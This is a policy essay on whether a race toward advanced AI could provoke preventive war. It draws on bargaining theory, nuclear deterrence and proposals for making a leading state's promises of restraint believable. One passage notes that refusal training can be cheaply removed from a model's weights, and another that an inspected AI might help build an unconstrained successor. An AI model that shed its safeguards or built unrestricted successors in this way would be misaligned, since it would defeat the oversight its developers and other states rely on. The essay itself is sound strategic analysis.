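In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead to preventive war. By AGI they mean AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

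Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the framework's four variables from the revised report: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the other state seems inevitable. The last includes the possibility that the other state might make excessive demands once it is stronger. The variables correspond closely to the numbers in the example. The expected shift and the later demands account for the difference between 40 and 70, and the prospects and costs of an attack determine the 50 and *r*.

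Under this framework, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect these to last. They would also have to believe that their enemies were committed to destroying them, and that force could stop the shift without causing a general war that would destroy them anyway. The framework implies a low overall probability because leaders might well believe one or two of these things but are unlikely to believe them all. Leaders facing a nuclear-armed opponent would find the last especially hard to believe.

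According to the RAND analysis, a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what it has gained, while a state trying to keep another from getting it must act on a forecast. This makes waiting riskier for a rival that is falling behind, because it might hold back from attacking the leader and then be attacked itself once it came close to building its own AGI.

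Clark takes the report to mean that the danger depends on whether national leaders become convinced that AI will be enormously powerful. An accurate warning from government advisers could therefore make an attack more likely. But keeping governments ignorant doesn't seem better, since they would then face a sudden shift with no plans for it.

Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic, at least about an open race to superintelligence. They think the leader can avoid a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not realise how much superintelligence matters, if it can keep the project secret, or if its adversaries think they can win the race themselves. The first condition conflicts with the usual argument for racing, which assumes that all sides understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible for such a large project. The third condition does not apply to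 a rival that expects to fall further behind.

An all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the rival as losing the race. But the rival might think it could keep a limited attack from spreading, particularly if it used cyber or conventional weapons. Having these milder weapons could therefore make an attack more likely, because the rival would expect less retaliation. In the example, a lower *r* has this effect.

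Their conclusion assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They take this assumption from advocates of racing and show that, if it holds, a race would be extremely dangerous. Someone who doubts the assumption can accept all their reasoning and still expect no attack.

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the other side's programme. It is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless from outside.

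They still think a government might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as they believe the United States did over Cuba in 1962. This would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, with each system helping to build a more capable successor. Most of the reasons for doubt would then disappear, because the threat would look real and dangerous.

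This could happen fairly suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think the current use of AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of the process. A low estimate of the risk made while governments are still sceptical may therefore be a poor guide to the risk a year or two later.

### How much a nuclear-armed rival can lose

Most of these arguments assume that a rival that falls far enough behind will lose nearly everything. Fearon disputes this in his 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI, so he thinks there is a limit to what a nuclear-armed rival can lose and that it has no reason to panic.

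The table shows what this does to the rival's choice. Escalation costs 50 plus 1,000*r* throughout.

| What the rival expects after conceding | Cost of conceding | Risk below which it escalates |
|---|---|---|
| No further demands | 40 | It never escalates |
| Further demands, kept small by its nuclear weapons | 45 | It never escalates |
| Further and much larger demands | 70 | 2% |
| Loss of its nuclear deterrent, and then its independence | 400 | 35% |

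If Fearon is right, the second row describes almost any state with a well-protected nuclear force. He says that for him to be wrong, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

The first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same moment. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance of destroying them all would be 82 percent. Fearon's main objection is that the attacker could never know these percentages, because thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together the first time and nobody can run a realistic test. The rival can make the problem harder by using decoys and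 by secretly choosing at random where to move its weapons, which no amount of intelligence would let the attacker predict.

A cyberattack might disable the rival's command systems without a missile strike. Fearon thinks the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons or overthrow its government. The rival can also isolate its nuclear systems from outside networks more strictly than it does today.

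He considers a perfect defence even less likely. The rival can build more missiles, or missiles that change course in flight. A desperate government might also hide small nuclear devices in an enemy's cities, using the routes by which smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries. If AI made the oceans transparent, China could move missile submarines to Qinghai Lake, far from any enemy's anti-submarine forces.

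Fearon concludes that neither great power should race regardless of the consequences or attack first out of fear that the other will get AGI. But he accepts that AI might somewhat improve a first strike's chance of success, and that the rival's efforts to restore its deterrent would also be dangerous. Drones and smuggled bombs that a government plants in advance, for example, could start a war by accident.

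One reply is that the rival only has to believe its deterrent is in danger. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon himself thinks this kind of mutual fear is more likely to cause trouble than a planned attack.

A leader needs to be almost sure of success to attempt a disarming strike, and Fearon argues convincingly that it could not be. That uncertainty protects the rival, but even moderate doubt about the future can frighten it into escalating. Suppose the rival largely agrees with Fearon, and sees a 90 percent chance that its weapons will keep later demands small and a 10 percent chance that it will lose its deterrent. Its expected loss from conceding is then about 80 (0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 400), and it escalates if *r* is below about 3 percent.

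But this reply holds only if the rival also believes that sabotage would save its deterrent. A government that attributes almost unlimited powers to AI might doubt that a few months' delay would make much difference. If sabotage only postpones the loss, the cost of escalation is well above 50.

The other reply is that superintelligence might get around Fearon's limits in ways nobody has thought of. Fearon doubts that people can usefully define something they cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, citing viruses before modern medicine. They also cite a comparison to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

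Fearon anticipated part of this. He writes that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, every threat is possible and no policy can protect against them all. Racing to get such powers first would not make sense either, he argues, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. This is a fair complaint about how people argue over superintelligence, but it does not make the threat less likely. Of the limits he describes, physics and random choice will constrain any machine, but decoys, hidden weapons and better-protected networks work only if the rival has them in place soon enough.

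For a rival that has the time, forces that are harder to find may be a better investment than sabotage. Suppose it could keep later demands small by spending 15 on such forces. Its total loss from conceding would then be 60, compared with 70 without them, and it would escalate only if *r* were below 1 percent. But it would have to finish the work before the leader learned to find its existing weapons, and new missile submarines take years to build.

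## What could make a concession safe

A rival with thirty days to answer an ultimatum doesn't have time to protect itself by hiding its weapons better, as a rival with years could, so it needs another way to stop the leader from making further demands. In the last example, the rival lost 40 by conceding if the leader made no further demands and 70 if it did, so a believable assurance would have been worth 30 to the rival. The rival has little reason to believe a mere promise of restraint, because the leader gives up nothing by making one.

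### Why strength makes reassurance harder

States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, but the threats often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that a target that gives in also damages its reputation, because others will expect it to give in again. A challenger can offset this damage by demanding less or giving the target something in return, but strong challengers tend to underestimate the damage and do too little to offset it.

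In the last example, the rival would lose 70 by conceding and 50 plus 1,000 times the risk of nuclear war by escalating. The leader could persuade it to concede with a smaller demand or a payment worth a little over 20. But if the leader thinks later demands account for only 15 of the rival's loss from conceding, not 30, it will offer only a little over 5. The rival would still lose almost 65 by conceding, so it will escalate if it puts the risk of nuclear war below about 1.5 percent.

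In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser gives the example of the Soviet Union's attempt to coerce Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a border farther from Leningrad. He was confident that the Finns would not dare to fight, and he barely reduced his demands. Finland refused, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland eventually ceded more territory than Stalin had first asked for.

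The same chapter suggests a simpler explanation, that strong states often fail because they ask for more and accept a higher risk of refusal. Their poor record therefore does not prove that targets distrust their assurances.

An experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, reported in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), gives more direct evidence. They asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if it refused. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

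Respondents rated the threat and the assurance on five-point scales. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

| Change in the scenario | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No clear change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

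Greater power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less believable. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so respondents were more willing to give in to a stronger China. A record of restraint made them about 13 percent less willing to resist and did not weaken the threat.

Extra power might do more harm than good if the target already believed the threat. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry it out, so extra power could still make the threat much more believable. An AI leader threatening a nuclear-armed rival may face similar doubt. But the experiment tested ordinary citizens, not officials, and the dispute over the islands was between other countries. Losing the islands would not have left the United States much less able to refuse the next demand.

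Sechser argues that targets resist, even to the point of fighting, to look tough and discourage future demands. Cebul and colleagues disagree. They think a target may simply expect intolerable demands whatever it does, in which case it might as well keep what it has. A leader could buy off a target that is protecting its reputation, but if the target expects intolerable demands regardless, the leader would have to change that expectation.

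Iraq's foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained in the 1990s that his country could go from 20 to 70 percent compliance with weapons inspectors and be treated as if it had done nothing. Libya's experience is even less encouraging. Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his early-stage nuclear programme after repeatedly seeking and receiving American assurances against regime change, but the United States intervened militarily against his government in 2011. Any government considering whether to give up its AI programme would know this history.

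### When complying makes the next demand easier

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) analyses concessions that weaken the state making them. In his model, two states divide territory in repeated rounds, and each division sets the odds of winning a war in the next round. One state makes all the demands, and the other accepts them or fights.

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and both states value each round 10 percent less than the one before. For the state facing the demands, the harm from a war would equal the benefit of owning all the territory for one round. That state will give up 1 percent of the whole territory each round, because no single loss is worth a war. If it began with half, it will have nothing left after about fifty rounds.

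If territory had no effect on military strength, the same state would give up 10 percent in the first round and nothing afterwards. When a concession affects future power, a target therefore concedes less at first but may lose far more in the end.

The gradual elimination in this example depends on one side making all the demands and on how strongly territory affects the odds. Fearon finds that concessions tend to lead to a stable division when losing territory changes the odds only slightly, but the weaker side can lose almost everything when small losses change the odds a lot.

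War may result if a small concession would sharply raise the other side's odds of winning a later war. Fearon suggests that giving up strategic territory such as the Golan Heights could have this effect. The state holding the territory may prefer to fight at once, because the other side cannot commit to not using its new advantage. But this leads to war only if the other side is dissatisfied enough to fight for a change.

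AI chips resemble territory in this model because they are both valuable in themselves and a source of power. Suppose a rival has 60,000 chips and needs 50,000 to train a competitive model. It could hand over the first 10,000 in small lots and stay in the race. Giving up the next lot would force it to drop out, so it would have much more reason to resist.

A demand to halt training has a similar effect even if the rival hands over nothing. Suppose the rival is six months behind and capability doubles every three months.

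| What happens over the next six months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|
| Both continue training | 4 |
| Only the rival halts | 16 |
| Both halt | 4 |
| Only the leader halts | 1 |

If only the rival halts, complying quadruples the ratio between the two sides. The leader may sincerely intend to ask for nothing more, but six months later it would face the same decision with a much larger advantage.

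Recognising a border or paying compensation would leave the AI balance largely unchanged. The rival has less to fear from such a concession, and Fearon's model suggests that the leader could get more of it at once. A leader that mainly wants a political settlement should therefore avoid asking for chips. But if the leader is worried about the rival's AI programme itself, a concession that leaves the programme alone will not satisfy it.

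### Promises from a much stronger leader

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. One difficulty, the power-shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The other, the type-shift problem, is that a restrained government may become aggressive because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

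In the paper's model, a rival that has received a convincing signal of restraint still attacks if it thinks the leading state is too likely to turn aggressive later. Suppose the rival would lose 100 in a preventive conflict and 400 if it lost its independence. It holds back only while it puts the chance of an aggressive turn at 25 percent or less. If each new administration has a 10 percent chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one is aggressive passes 25 percent with the third.

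The leader can try to make its promise believable by accepting a cost. The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost, which differ in when the leader incurs them and whether it can avoid them. The table uses an invented cost of 120 and an aggressive leader that would gain 100 by dominating the rival.

| Kind of cost | Example | Leader's payoff if it dominates | Leader's payoff if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
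| Tying hands: the leader pays only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | −20 | 0 |
| Sunk: the leader pays now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI obey limits | −20 | −120 |
| Instalment: the leader pays later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | −20 | −120 |
| Reducible: the leader pays now and recovers the cost by holding back | Assets deposited with a third party | −20 | 0 |

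Tying hands and reducible costs would restrain this leader because they make holding back its better option. Sunk and instalment costs would not, because the leader incurs them whether or not it holds back. They also don't reveal its intentions, because an aggressive leader can match any cost that a restrained leader would accept. If the leader would lose 30 from a preventive attack, a restrained leader would accept costs of up to 30 to avoid one. An aggressive leader would accept up to 130, because it also wants to keep its chance to dominate.

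If AI raised this leader's gain from domination to 1,000, none of the four would still restrain it, because dominating would be worth 880 in every row. Reputation is an especially weak restraint, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state needs other governments' goodwill less. According to the paper, though, ruling as a hated hegemon would still have some drawbacks.

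A foreclosure guarantee would avoid this problem by making domination impossible, for example by ensuring that the leader's AI cannot or will not help with it. Such a guarantee would bind even a much stronger leader, but nobody knows how to provide one. The rival would have to verify the AI systems it knew about and be sure there were no secret ones. An AI system that passed inspection might still invent a weapon that worked without its help, or help build a successor without such limits.

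These measures also fall short because they concern only a state's survival, and a target of coercion needs assurance against further demands too. A leader could respect the rival's independence and still demand more chips or better trade terms every year. In the earlier example, a guarantee of survival might reduce the loss from conceding from 400 to 70, but only an assurance against further demands would reduce it to 40.

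### Rules, deposits and automatic penalties

The leader could begin by writing respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. This would show what the leader currently wants, and a public process for changing the rules would make a reversal easier to notice. But the specification and the process would hardly bind the leader once it grew stronger. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse requests, and the leader could also train another model.

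Limits built into chips would be harder to remove. They might stop an AI system from acquiring certain dangerous abilities while leaving it useful for other work. The technology may need several more years of development. Even then, the limits would not bind a leader that could secretly make unrestricted chips. Ordinary scientific research might also still give the leader new weapons.

Legal limits can also be too narrow. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests giving Congress more control over first strikes, but one earlier proposal covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not cover an AI-enabled attack, which might need no soldiers and take less than a week.

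Under an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold some of the leader's assets and would keep or destroy them if the leader broke its promise. If the leader got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its promise. The paper's most practical suggestion is therefore to keep a large number of the leader's AI chips abroad indefinitely. The leader could use them remotely, but the host government could seize them.

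Whether this would bind a much stronger leader depends on the size of the deposit. A fixed number of chips would matter less as the leader built more, so the deposit would need to be a share of its chips, say a third, that grows with its power. The host would also have to be able to destroy the chips before the leader could take them back by force. The leader, in turn, would have to accept a foreign government's control over much of its computing power.

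Automatic degradation would disable some of the leader's own assets, perhaps by cutting power to its military data centres, if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted within a set period to keep them lifted.

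A mechanism that shuts down the leader's systems on evidence of an attack could bind a stronger leader only if it covered nearly everything the leader might use. A leader that expected to break its promise would build a second set of data centres beyond the mechanism's reach. The rival might also fake evidence of an attack to trigger the shutdown. A simpler constraint, such as a missile that disables itself in the rival's airspace, would be easier to agree on but would leave other weapons unrestricted.

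### What the rival has to believe

*Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that the United States would find it very hard to convince adversaries of its restraint if they are certain that it will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. It might still be possible with a major political effort and technical breakthroughs. The task is easier if adversaries doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them, and the paper considers these conditions more realistic.

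With the figures used above, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 25 percent chance of losing its independence. A rival certain of the first two points must therefore believe that the leader is at least 75 percent likely to hold back. If it instead considers each of the three points 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, the overall chance is 34 percent. Even imperfect measures might persuade the rival that the chance of misuse is 50 percent rather than 70, which would bring the overall chance just below 25 percent.

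An ultimatum works against this kind of reassurance, because a leader that threatens its rival to extract a concession shows that it will use its advantage. If the rival's estimate of the chance of misuse rises from 70 to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 39 percent. The leader would therefore do better to put its restraint measures in place before making a demand. That also carries some risk, because once others know a leader can bind itself, they may press it to make commitments it would rather avoid.

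### Settlements in steps

The two sides can also reduce the need for trust by exchanging concessions in stages. Suppose meeting the leader's full demand would leave the rival worse off by 40. The rival could comply in ten steps, giving up 4 at each step and receiving something worth at least 4 in return. If the leader stopped reciprocating, the rival would lose 4 on that step and could refuse the rest.

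This works only if the leader cannot easily take back what it has given in return. It can reimpose sanctions in a day, but rebuilding dismantled interceptors would take much longer. Compensation that protects the rival's ability to retaliate is particularly useful because it offsets the power the rival gives up. But compensating the rival in steps will not work if one step shifts the balance of power sharply. In the chip example, the two sides would need a separate arrangement for the lot that takes the rival below 50,000.

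A staged settlement replaces one large deadline with a series of smaller ones. This helps when the rival needs ten months to comply fully but the leader can keep up its threat for only three, because each step can have a deadline within the leader's limit. The penalty for missing a deadline is also more believable, since the leader only has to withhold the next payment.

Splitting a concession into stages gives the rival more chances to stall. If it delays each of ten steps by two weeks, it gains almost five months without missing any date by enough to justify a serious response. The leader could reduce the payment for every week of delay, but the rival could then complain about late payments in the same way. Stages suit a rival that expects to catch up, because it grows stronger as the process goes on. A rival that expects to fall behind has to worry that the leader will demand more for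 the later steps.

Joint limits deal with that worry by slowing the shift in power. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war would fall by 30 points during a six-month round of talks, and the two sides' combined losses from fighting would equal 20 points. When nearly all the value at stake lies in the future, no settlement can survive a fall of that size. If both sides agree to slow their AI development so that the fall is only 15 points, a settlement becomes possible, though it could still fail if the decline continued for long enough.

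The leader gives up more under a joint halt than if only the rival stopped, and it has to let inspectors into its own data centres. In return, the rival no longer falls further behind by complying. The two sides can make the halt temporary, so that it lapses unless the rival meets the next condition by a set date. The leader then threatens only to resume its own work. That should worry a rival that expects to fall behind, but one that expects to catch up might welcome the end of the halt. Each renewal also gives both sides another chance to delay and more time to hide forbidden work.

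### Resilience as an alternative to trust

"AGI Rideout", the strategy of resilience and defence that Frelinger and Mueller propose for the United States, depends much less on whether anyone believes a promise. It borrows from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to keep the country's options open however AI develops, and does not try to slow AI down.

A state that can withstand its opponent's AI has less reason to issue an ultimatum about it. A rival that was similarly prepared could make concessions more safely, because it could refuse further demands. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. The essay accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, and treats resilience as more important.

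According to the paper, this approach should work because AI should advance in many small, uneven steps, leaving both sides time to adapt, though leaders might behave differently if they saw a single threshold approaching. Resilience may therefore come too late under explosive growth, when a rival would be most afraid to concede.

Resilience would make a concession safer only if both sides improved their protection at a similar pace. If the leader protects its data centres while the rival's forces remain vulnerable, sabotage becomes a weaker option for the rival, and the leader has less to fear from pressing its demands.
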